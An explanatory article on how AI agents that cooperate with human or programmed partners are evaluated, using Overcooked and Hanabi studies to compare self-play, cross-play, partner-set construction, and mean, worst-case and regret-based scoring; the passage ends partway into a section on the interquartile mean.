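# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of AI agents that work with different human partners

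## Why agents that cooperate well with themselves can fail with people

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action in pursuit of a goal. Developers build some agents to share a task with a partner, which can be a person or another program. For example, a warehouse robot might work beside another manufacturer's robots, or a software assistant might help a user it has never met. Most of the partners an agent meets in use will have had no part in its training, so its developers need to find out beforehand how well it works with strangers. They usually test it with a number of unfamiliar partners and take the mean of the scores. An agent can have a good mean score and still fail completely with a few partners, so a rival proposal is to judge it by how it does with the worst partner it could plausibly meet.

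Both methods exist because agents that work very well with copies of themselves often do badly with other partners. Much of the evidence comes from games, where researchers can change the partner and keep everything else the same. In one of the two most popular games, players make soup together.

### The soup kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified the video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move about a small grid. To score, they must put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns the players a shared reward of 20 points, whoever did the work. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps. Under the rules in *On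 the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), the pot starts cooking automatically when the third onion goes in, and if both players try to move to the same square at once, neither moves.

There are five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel round a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything a soup needs. In Counter Circuit, the best plan is to pass onions across the central counter instead of carrying them round it, but few people see this at once.

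A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. For example, a cook's policy might be to always carry an onion to the nearest pot that still has room. The *return* is the total reward a team earns in one game, so at 20 points per soup, eight soups give a return of 160. J(π, p) is the expected return when an agent with policy π works with partner p. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of dividing or ordering the work, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. For example, both cooks could walk clockwise, or both could walk anticlockwise.

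The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. If a cook only carries onions to the pot, the best response is to do all the plating and serving. Nobody can compute exact best responses in large games. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, estimates most of them by training agents against a given partner and taking the highest return that any agent in the collection earns with that partner.

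In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with a copy of itself or with its training partner. In *cross-play*, it works with a partner from a separate training run.

### Two perfect teams that score zero together

In a simplified version of the ring-shaped kitchen, each cook makes only one decision, which is the direction to circle. If the cooks choose the same direction, their soup gets served. Otherwise, they block each other for the whole game.

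| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes clockwise** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent goes anticlockwise** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one training run produces a team of cooks that moves clockwise and another produces a team that moves anticlockwise. Each team scores a perfect 1 with itself, so self-play testing finds no fault in either, but a cook from the first team paired with a cook from the second scores 0. Nothing in the game favours one direction, so across many runs about half the teams will go each way. The mean cross-play score will then be about one half, even though every pair scores either 0 or 1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots that learn to swerve left or right and then crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

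Strangers find it harder to coordinate when they have more equally good options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers and score 1 point if they match. They can only guess, so their expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1, the sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Guessing among the other nine yields about 0.11. Self-play training never settles on the 0.9 lever, because two copies that learn together can agree on any lever and so choose one worth 1.

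Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, even though the programs had never played against those experts before. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why this works in competitive games but can fail in cooperative ones. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes its opponent will make the best reply and expects 3 points. If the human blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent assumes its partner will make a good move, which would give them both 8. If the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

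Researchers measure this problem by training the same method several times and pairing each resulting agent with itself and every other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, in which S training runs give an S × S table of returns. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large difference between the two means that the agents depend on habits peculiar to their own run. In nearly all published work, the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training.

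Hanabi, another popular game in the field, is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. The maximum score is 25. When Hu and colleagues tested one leading method, it scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner responded by playing the second.

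### The 2019 experiment with people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents would do better with people if their training included a model of people. They recorded pairs of humans playing in each kitchen, split the recordings in two, and trained a program on each half to imitate human play. They used one imitator as a training partner and kept the other for testing as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for people. Self-play agents did far worse with the proxy than with themselves, and struggled to match even the plain imitator. Agents trained with the first imitator did much better.

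The agents then played with 60 people recruited through Amazon's online labour marketplace. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three types of agent: a self-play agent, an agent from a small group that had trained with one another, or an agent that had trained with the human imitator. The agent trained with the human imitator scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the group-trained agents).

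The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people improved the self-play agents' results by adapting to them. In Cramped Room, these agents always delivered soup by one route, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring, the agents usually allowed for traffic in only one direction, and collisions continued until the human gave up. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the other one.

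The appendix reports that many participants made no attempt to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. The researchers removed these games and broken recordings, 41 games in total, before the analysis. With the games put back, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The human records used for training had gone through a similar filter, which dropped teams that did worse than roughly what one person could manage alone. Both decisions are defensible, but the published comparison covers only cooperative people, which limits what it shows about difficult partners.

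### Clashing habits or unfamiliar situations

For some years, the natural explanation for this result was that self-play agents and humans follow different conventions. Humans also differ among themselves. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) studied 25 people playing Coordination Ring and found that they did not share a single way of working. But a partner can also cause trouble by producing situations the agent has never seen. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) point out that self-play training covers only the situations that two policies create as they adapt to each other, and that a new partner changes the mix of situations.

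Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play. For a second set of ten, they collected game states from cross-play between the agents and used them as starting points for further self-play. This made the second set familiar with unusual situations without letting separately trained agents develop shared conventions, because no agent ever trained with a partner from another run.

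| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, ordinary agents delivered about eight soups when paired with themselves but three when paired with each other. Varied starting points raised the second figure to seven. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens mostly test whether an agent copes with unfamiliar states. This explanation fits the results in Forced Coordination very well but fits those in Coordination Ring less well, because a gap of 71 points remains there. Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation for their own result and thought it unlikely.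 The later data make it a good deal more likely, but the experiment included no people, so it doesn't settle what happens with humans.

The first two rows of the table also call for caution, because agents that score well in cross-play can still do badly with people. Judged by cross-play, Cramped Room is solved. Yet when Gessler and colleagues played it with the agents that Carroll's team had released, the agents failed once plates were left on several counters. They stood in a corner, or picked up and put down the same onion. In Hanabi, the self-play bot tested by Hu and colleagues scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only by seed, but averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. A bot trained to ignore arbitrary choices, such as which colour means what, averaged 15.75 with the same people.

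OvercookedV2, the new version of the game, makes conventions matter by hiding the recipe from one cook. Self-play teams invent signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that mean nothing to anyone else. In one kitchen, they scored 145 with themselves and −81 in cross-play. Varying the starting points raised the cross-play score only to −55.

That gap has since almost closed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write cooking policies as computer code, test them in self-play, and aim for good results with partners written independently in other runs. In the same kitchen, policies from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play. Results were nearly as even in most other kitchens, though in one of them policies from Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120. Capability alone does not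 explain these results, because the more capable models produced the wider gaps when told to maximise the self-play score instead. All the partners were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

### Two definitions of the goal

*Zero-shot coordination* is one of two things researchers mean by success with strangers. In Hu and colleagues' formulation, several designers build agents separately. They can agree on a training method but cannot consult each other about particular tasks, and the problem is to find the best method to agree on. Each agent's partner is therefore another agent built to work with strangers, and neither has time to learn about the other during the task. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method, tests this directly. It is also a simple first check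 before testing with people, because a method whose own runs cannot cooperate is unlikely to do better with humans.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is an older and broader problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, compare it to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or knows first aid. The partners can be of any kind. Some may be old programs that nobody can change any more, and some may not know they are in a team. The agent has to find out what its partners can do and adapt to them. An assistant that serves the public is in this position, since its users did not train by any agreed method.

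### How to compare two candidates

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test, and most evaluations today still follow its outline. It compares two candidate agents over a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates. Each teammate must be competent, meaning that for every task, some team drawn from the pool includes that teammate and has an expected score of at least a fixed minimum, s_min.

1. Draw a task at random.
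2. Draw a team of two or more from the pool, at random among those that can expect at least s_min on this task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and add the team's score to that candidate's total. Do the same with the second candidate.
5. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for this pool and these tasks.

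Both candidates face the same teammates on the same tasks, so neither has an easier test. The minimum threshold excludes teams that would have failed whichever candidate joined them. How high to set it is disputed, because a strict threshold also excludes partners the agent may well meet.

Each candidate plays equally often, so comparing totals is the same as comparing averages. Suppose candidate A earns 120 points in each of three draws, while B earns 200, 200 and 0. B wins by 400 to 360, even though B and one of its three partners served no soup. Stone and colleagues write that a successful agent "must perform well with any set of teammates", but their procedure can favor an agent that fails with some of them.

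Which agent comes out ahead in this example depends on three choices that every evaluation of this kind involves. The first is which partners to include. Without the third partner, B looks better than A with every partner. The second is how much weight each partner gets. *JaxAHT* weights them equally and describes this as common practice, but if six users in ten resemble the third partner, A averages 120 and B 80. The third is how to combine the scores into one number. With equal weights, B has the higher mean, but A has the higher minimum score. Another option is *regret*, the difference between an agent's return and the best response's return with the same partner, which depends on whether any agent could have served a soup with the third partner.

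## How evaluations choose their partners

The choice of partners can decide which agent looks best. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested several Hanabi agents with three kinds of partner: agents from other runs of the same method, two programs trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot. The bot is a community project that follows a written set of conventions human players often agree to use. The table gives mean scores out of 25.

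| Hanabi player | Other runs of the same method | Programs trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for varied choices | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

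A developer who tested only with other runs of the same method would pick the self-play agent, which scores 4.4 with a partner that follows common human conventions. Off-Belief Learning, a method that restricts what agents may infer from each other's past actions, does as well as Claude's first set of programs when the partners imitate people, but their scores differ by almost ten points when the partner is the Will-Hanabi bot.

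### Partners trained by the same method

The easiest way to get unfamiliar partners is to rerun the same training method with new random seeds. These partners can stand in for products that other developers built with that method. They don't represent people, except perhaps those whose reasoning happens to follow the same principles as the method.

Another developer would also write different code, so agents trained from new seeds might be too similar even for this limited purpose. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested this with Other-Play, a method that trains agents to ignore arbitrary choices. They produced 22 versions of it, varying details such as the type of neural network and how the learning rate changes over time, and trained eight agents with each version to play Yokai, a cooperative card game. They dropped eleven versions that fell short of a minimum self-play score. Among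 the rest, agents averaged 4.85 when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired within the same version.

In this case, new seeds were a fair substitute for new developers. But the study covers one method and one game, and a single team wrote all the versions. Dropping half of the versions also removed the partners that a less successful developer would have produced, which an agent could well meet in practice.

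A few weak runs can distort this kind of test. In one of the remaining versions, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent played with every other, 18 of the 28 possible pairs would include at least one of those three. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each agent in only one pairing per version.

Pairing agents from training runs with different random seeds is a demanding test when a task has many equally good conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents must each reach a different goal, with 24 ways to assign the goals. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own teammates but 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with partners that avoided particular situations scored 957 with agents from other runs.

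Self-play partners are a poor test for agents that trained with self-play partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, compared two groups of self-play partners trained from different random seeds and found that they behaved much alike, so test partners meant to be unfamiliar were close to the ones the agents had trained with.

### Partners trained by other methods

Kang and colleagues also pair their agents with agents from rival methods. This resembles a warehouse where robots from different manufacturers share a floor. The comparison can be unfair if the rivals are also candidates, because a candidate may have trained with some of the partners or be one of them. Removing the overlap doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the candidates then face different sets of partners.

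Chirra and colleagues paired policies that different language models had written. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, these mixed pairs did better than the best earlier methods had done when policies from separate runs of the same method were paired. The policies written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pair. But language models learn from much of the same material, so policies written by rival companies' models may be more alike than they seem. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared material may help the policies coordinate.

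Developers built nearly all of these partners to maximize shared return. None of them represents a person who is tired, distracted or mainly interested in something other than making soup.

### Hand-written partners

A programmer can give a partner almost any habit. *JaxAHT* includes one cook that only handles onions, another that only plates and delivers, and a third that does the whole job alone. Each has an adjustable tendency to leave things on counters. For a grid game about gathering food, the library has an "entitled" player that won't approach a piece of food until its teammate stands next to it. One of its eight hand-written Hanabi players, called Flawed, makes risky plays and gives hints at random.

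Rule-based partners can represent people with a fixed role or a stubborn habit. They cannot represent people who change their approach during a game, or habits the programmer did not think of. Wang and colleagues rate them as highly as human players for variety and for resemblance to the partners an agent will meet in use. Their drawback is that good rules for a complicated game take a lot of work to write.

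An agent's average return with hand-written partners depends heavily on how much those partners can do alone. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on records of play with 80 learned partners, then tested them with four families of hand-written partners in OvercookedV2. The table shows the returns in one kitchen for the two main types of agent, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, and for an agent that acts at random.

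| Partner family, from least to most independent | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Territory | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Assembly-line | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Utility-greedy | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 |
| Mean | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

The utility-greedy cooks account for about four-fifths of the trained agents' average, and they do nearly as well with a partner that presses keys at random. Adding more of these cooks to the partner set would raise every agent's average without making any agent a better partner. Across all six familiar kitchens, the two trained agents averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and the random agent also averaged 7.4.

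In another kitchen, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored −23.4 with the recipe-aware cooks, while the random agent scored 0. OvercookedV2 deducts points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative. Both trained agents were supposed to work out a partner's habits from the record of play, but their scores stayed flat over 100 games. The zeros in the table are harder to interpret without the returns of the best responses.

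### Half-trained partners

Researchers get less skilled partners by saving copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training. Early checkpoints act almost at random, and later ones can do part of the task. Fictitious Co-Play, a common training method, uses both checkpoints and fully trained agents as practice partners.

Partly trained checkpoints can stand in for beginners who work slowly and waste moves, but they make different kinds of mistakes. A person who knows the recipe but presses the wrong key behaves differently from a network that has not yet learned to use plates. Beginners also improve, sometimes within a single game, whereas a checkpoint stays the same.

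### Programs that imitate people

Human proxies come closer to real users, but only to the users whose play was recorded. The AH2AC2 benchmark, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), provides the Hanabi proxies that Chirra and colleagues used. *JaxAHT* says these proxies are based on about 100,000 human games, while Chirra and colleagues say more than 147,000. Researchers can access the proxies only through an evaluation service, which makes it hard to train an agent on the test partners.

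The proxies score 23.8 out of 25 when they play with copies of themselves, so they can represent strong players but hardly beginners. The benchmark's leaderboard lists mean and median scores, which would not reveal a rare disaster. According to the benchmark's paper, the ultimate check on the proxies is direct play between people and AI.

Filtering narrows the range of people further. For the food-gathering game, the team behind *JaxAHT* paid 180 people to play eight recorded games each with a program. The researchers then removed anyone who met at least one of three conditions:

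- more than 35% of the person's actions failed
- the person stood idle for more than 15% of the time
- the person scored zero in at least five of the eight games

The filter, which was meant to remove people who were not playing in good faith, left 1,299 of 1,440 games. It surely caught some of those people, but confused newcomers also make moves that fail, and cautious ones wait. Someone can also score zero repeatedly because the program is a bad partner, and those games matter most in a worst-case test. The researchers then trained a proxy to earn high returns while staying close to the remaining records, which makes it even less like people who struggle.

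Wang and colleagues say the proxies in Overcooked also lack the variety of real players. Tests of chat assistants similarly use language models to play the user.

### Human volunteers

Real people are the only partners that adapt to an agent the way its future users will. But experiments with them are expensive and can't be repeated exactly, so developers can't run them for every small change to an agent.

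Published studies test agents with a fairly narrow group. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university's internal platform and had usable data from 145. All were between 18 and 35, and about half had played the original video game. Each person played with seven agents in each of two kitchens, for about a minute at a time. Pay depended partly on performance, with a bonus for reaching 160 points, so everyone had a financial reason to cooperate.

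Kang and colleagues tested their agents with 40 people, again in one-minute games. The agents generally scored lower than with artificial partners, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience of Overcooked. If that is right, a study that recruits mainly experienced players will overestimate how well an agent works with the public. People who would ignore an assistant, or give up on it in the first week, are unlikely to take part in any of these experiments.

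### How ZSC-Eval builds a partner set

Wang and colleagues wanted more varied partners than self-play provides, without having to record people. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, is based on the assumption that a reward function can describe what a partner wants. For example, a cook who likes handling onions gets extra points for picking them up. The toolkit builds a partner set in five steps.

1. **Sample preferences.** The designer lists events that can happen in the game, and the toolkit gives them random weights. The partner's reward is r_w = r + w·φ, where r is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just happened and w contains their weights. In Overcooked, picking up an onion can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points, and standing still can be worth −0.1, 0 or 0.1. No weight can be larger than 20 in either direction, and at most three events can have a weight other than zero.
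2. **Train pairs.** For each set of preferences, two cooks learn together. One receives r_w and becomes the partner. The other receives only the ordinary reward and becomes an approximate best response to that partner. This produced up to 194 pairs per kitchen, and the researchers discarded any pair that could not deliver a soup.
3. **Describe the best responses.** The toolkit counts how often each event happens when a partner plays with its best response.
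4. **Select a varied subset.** It looks for the group of partners whose best responses differ most.
5. **Add weaker versions.** For the selected partners, it adds earlier checkpoints that earn about half as much with the same best response.

The finished set has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen, and each agent plays 50 games with every partner.

The fourth step compares best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. A cook who only carries onions and a cook who carries onions but often stops to rest both need someone else to do the plating, so testing an agent with both reveals little more than testing it with one.

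To measure variety, ZSC-Eval lists the event counts of each best response. It multiplies every two lists entry by entry, including each list with itself, and puts the sums of the products in a table. The determinant of this table is large when the best responses differ and close to zero when they are similar. Suppose that best response A picks up three onions and delivers no soup (3, 0), B picks up no onions and delivers three soups (0, 3), and C picks up three onions and delivers one soup (3, 1). The determinant is 81 for A and B, and 9 for A and C.

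- For A and B, the table is [9, 0; 0, 9], and its determinant is 9 × 9 − 0 × 0 = 81.
- For A and C, the table is [9, 9; 9, 10], and its determinant is 9 × 10 − 9 × 9 = 9.

A and B are the more varied pair. There are far too many possible groups to check, so ZSC-Eval repeatedly draws groups at random using a *determinantal point process*, which makes each group's probability proportional to its determinant. It then keeps the group with the highest determinant.

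This method is meant to cover every kind of partner, however rare or common among real people, so an equally weighted mean over the set does not estimate the average user's experience. The wide coverage is an advantage for a worst-case test.

Other parts of the design make it weaker as a worst-case test. Wang and colleagues limit the weights and the number of events to eliminate unusual behaviour. They keep the ordinary game reward in the formula to prevent sabotage, and the rule about delivering at least one soup removes more candidates. These choices are sensible for comparing how agents perform with typical partners, but they exclude people with several odd habits at once and people who want something that isn't on the designer's list. If an agent's lowest score on this set is good, that shows only that it copes with fairly ordinary partners who want to make soup. Wang and colleagues acknowledge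 that the list of events takes careful work by hand and can't cover everything that happens in real use.

### Comparing the rankings with human results

Wang and colleagues checked their partner set against the experiment with 145 people. They ranked five training methods by their results with people and by their results with three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the ranking based on results with people, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

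| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval matched the human rankings best overall, although the human proxy did equally well in Coordination Ring. The comparison covers only five methods, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation by 0.10. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, so the rankings differed only in the order of the other four methods. With self-play excluded, ZSC-Eval's correlations are 0.80 and 1.00, and the correlation for self-play partners in Counter Circuit drops to −0.80, nearly the reverse of the human ranking. A random ordering of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one exactly. These results are good evidence against using self-play partners in Counter Circuit, but weaker evidence that ZSC-Eval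 can replace people.

One of the four remaining methods, Hidden-utility Self-Play, trains agents with partners built much like ZSC-Eval's. It ranked first in 48% of the toolkit's Overcooked comparisons. Some of that success may come from familiarity with this kind of partner, which is the problem Wang and colleagues find in other evaluations. People also ranked the method first in Counter Circuit, so familiarity can't fully explain its success.

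The human ranking reflects overall scores, so agreement with it is not evidence that an agent's lowest score with generated partners predicts its lowest score with people.

### Difficulties with expert partners

Wang and colleagues divided their partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half, and measured how close each agent came to the best response's return. By this measure, agents did worse with the more skilled half. Training with a larger population of partners also helped less with that half, probably because the training methods don't produce enough different kinds of expert.

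Raw scores can hide this, because a skilled cook may serve plenty of soup even with poor help. The loss shows up only when the score is compared with what a good partner would have achieved. A developer would miss it by testing mainly with beginners and checkpoints, or by looking for the worst partner only among the weakest.

### Partner sets in use in 2026

*JaxAHT*, released in September 2026, uses partner sets that contain hand-written programs, agents from four training methods and, for two of its three games, agents that imitate people. Each partner has equal weight in the average, so the influence of each type is proportional to the number of partners of that type.

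The library's benchmark shows how the choice of partners can affect a ranking. It compares training methods on five tasks, with up to 140 combinations of settings for each method. The researchers chose the settings using a separate group of partners, so that no method could be tuned to the test partners. No method was best on every task, but three were strongest overall: Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi (which trains partners to follow different conventions) and ROTATE (which keeps generating partners that the current agent handles badly). COLE was often the weakest but did best with ordinary self-play partners, so a test set with more of them would have improved its ranking.

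The benchmark has some overlap between training and testing. CoMeDi generated practice partners for one of the candidates, and the test set includes separate CoMeDi agents. Fictitious Co-Play practises with self-play agents, which the test set also includes. Overlap alone doesn't explain the results, because ROTATE did well with no related agents in the test set, while two other methods that had related agents there were not among the leaders.

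The benchmark also tested agents with a separate component for modelling their partners. The component helped in Overcooked, where the cooks need to take complementary roles, but made little difference in the food-gathering game and markedly lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi. Agents in the benchmark sometimes did better with a partner than the estimated best response to that partner, probably because the estimates came mostly from agents trained with only one difficult partner, whereas the benchmark's agents had learned from many. Any score that relies on such estimates can make an agent look closer to the best possible result than it is.

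Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a smaller protocol in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, which appeared in October. They studied a cooking game where players see only the nearby part of the kitchen. Following earlier work that includes ZSC-Eval, they built 24 candidate partners per kitchen, selected 12 that behave differently, and had each agent play ten games with each. They also asked 66 people to play with three of the agents. People scored highest with the new agent and most often ranked it first.

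With the 12 artificial partners, the new agent averaged 249 in an open kitchen, and the next best agent averaged 166. In a kitchen where neither cook can do the whole job, the new agent averaged 25.4 with a standard error of 8.9. If Yang and colleagues calculated that error across the 12 partners, the standard deviation is about 31, which is larger than the mean. That spread suggests that a few partners did well with the agent while many earned little or nothing, but the mean and standard error don't show which ones.

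## How scores with many partners become one number

After an agent has played with every partner in the set, researchers have a list of scores. Most reduce the list to a single number before comparing agents, and how they do it can determine which agent ranks first.

In an invented example, two agents each play with the same ten partners. Agent A gets a perfect score with nine of them and zero with the tenth, while Agent B gets 80 points with all ten.

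| | Partners 1 to 9 (each) | Partner 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 100 | 0 |
| **Agent B** | 80 | 80 |
| **Best response** | 100 | 90 |

The best response earns 90 points with partner 10, so that partner is able to cooperate, and the zero is A's own failure.

### Six summaries of the same scores

J(π, p_i) is again the agent's expected return with partner p_i, and n is the number of partners. The returns sorted from lowest to highest are x_1 to x_n.

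The *mean return*, (1/n) Σ J(π, p_i), is 90 for A and 80 for B, so A is the better agent by this measure. The mean is still the usual target, and Chirra and colleagues used it as the target for their language models in 2026.

The *normalised return* is J(π, p_i) / J(BR(p_i), p_i), where BR(p_i) is the best response to partner p_i. It is the share of achievable points that the agent earns with that partner. A's normalised return is 1 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, so its mean is 0.90. B's is 0.80 with nine partners and 80/90, or 0.89, with the tenth, so its mean is 0.81. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang et al.) calls this ratio Best Response Proximity, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) calls it "coordination efficiency".

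The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of ten is two and a half, so two scores at each end drop out and the next one in counts half:

(½x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_6 + x_7 + ½x_8) / 5

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) splits scores in the same way to get an interquartile mean from only three training runs. In the example, A gets a perfect 100 and B gets 80.

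The *minimum* is x_1, the agent's return with its worst partner. It is 0 for A and 80 for B.

The *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean score over the worst-scoring fraction α of partners. With ten partners and α = 0.2, it is the mean of the two lowest scores, (x_1 + x_2)/2, which is 50 for A and 80 for B. At α = 0.1, the tail average of ten scores is the minimum, and at α = 1 it is the mean of all ten. A and B tie at α = 0.5, because A's five lowest scores are one 0 and four 100s, which average 80. A scores higher at any larger α.

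A tail average can also cover individual games instead of partners. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) computes one over repeated test games with a single fixed policy. The two versions can give different results. If an agent earns 200 in half its games with a partner and 0 in the other half, its average with that partner is 100, and only a tail average over games reflects the zeros.

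*Regret* is J(BR(p_i), p_i) − J(π, p_i), the points an agent loses by not being the best response to partner p_i. *Maximum regret* is the largest regret over the partner set. A loses nothing with the first nine partners and 90 points with the tenth, so its maximum regret is 90. B loses 20 points with each of the first nine and 10 with the tenth, so its maximum regret is 20.

*ROTATE* (2025) points out that an agent with a maximum regret of zero would match the best response with every partner. This is usually impossible. For example, in the simplified ring kitchen, where each cook only chooses a direction, an agent that cannot see its partner's choice minimizes its maximum regret by tossing a coin. Its regret is then one half with either kind of partner.

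### Adding a partner nobody can score with

Suppose an eleventh partner stands in front of the serving counter for the whole game. Nobody can deliver a soup, so A, B and the best response all score 0 with this partner.

| Summary | A, ten partners | B, ten partners | A, eleven partners | B, eleven partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 90 | 80 | 82 | 73 |
| Mean normalised return | 0.90 | 0.81 | undefined | undefined |
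| Interquartile mean | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Minimum | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail average, worst fifth | 50 | 80 | 9 | 44 |
| Maximum regret | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |

Adding a partner with whom every agent scores 0 makes the two agents tie on the minimum, although only one of them fails with a partner who can cooperate. One such partner makes the minimum useless for comparing agents. Maximum regret stays the same because even the best response scores 0 with this partner, so each agent's regret there is 0. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer regret. When the paper uses the minimum instead, it assumes that no partner can completely cancel out what the agent does.

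The normalised return with the eleventh partner is 0 divided by 0, so researchers have to leave such partners out. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CooT* when they tested an agent that adapts to a new partner by consulting records of their recent games. They list best-response returns for 55 partners in five kitchens, and three of the returns are zero.

The minimum score and the maximum regret can rank agents differently even when an agent can score points with every partner. Villin and colleagues trained agents to play three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 4 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. The training partners followed nine fixed strategies, including one that always defected.

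| What the agent trained for | Mean return | Minimum | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest minimum | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each agent came first on the summary it trained for. Nobody can earn more than 3 points in three rounds with a partner who always defects, so 3 is the highest possible minimum. The second agent reached it by defecting most of the time, and it had the highest regret of the three. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 12 points each, compared with 3 each for two who defect throughout. The minimum depended on the partner who offered the least, so training on it did not reward the agent for doing well with anyone else.

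### Why the interquartile mean can hide failures

Researchers adopted the interquartile mean to cope with having few training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines how papers compare training methods on sets of Atari video games. Five runs on each of about 50 games can take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, so most papers report only a few runs. With so few, one lucky or unlucky run can change the result.

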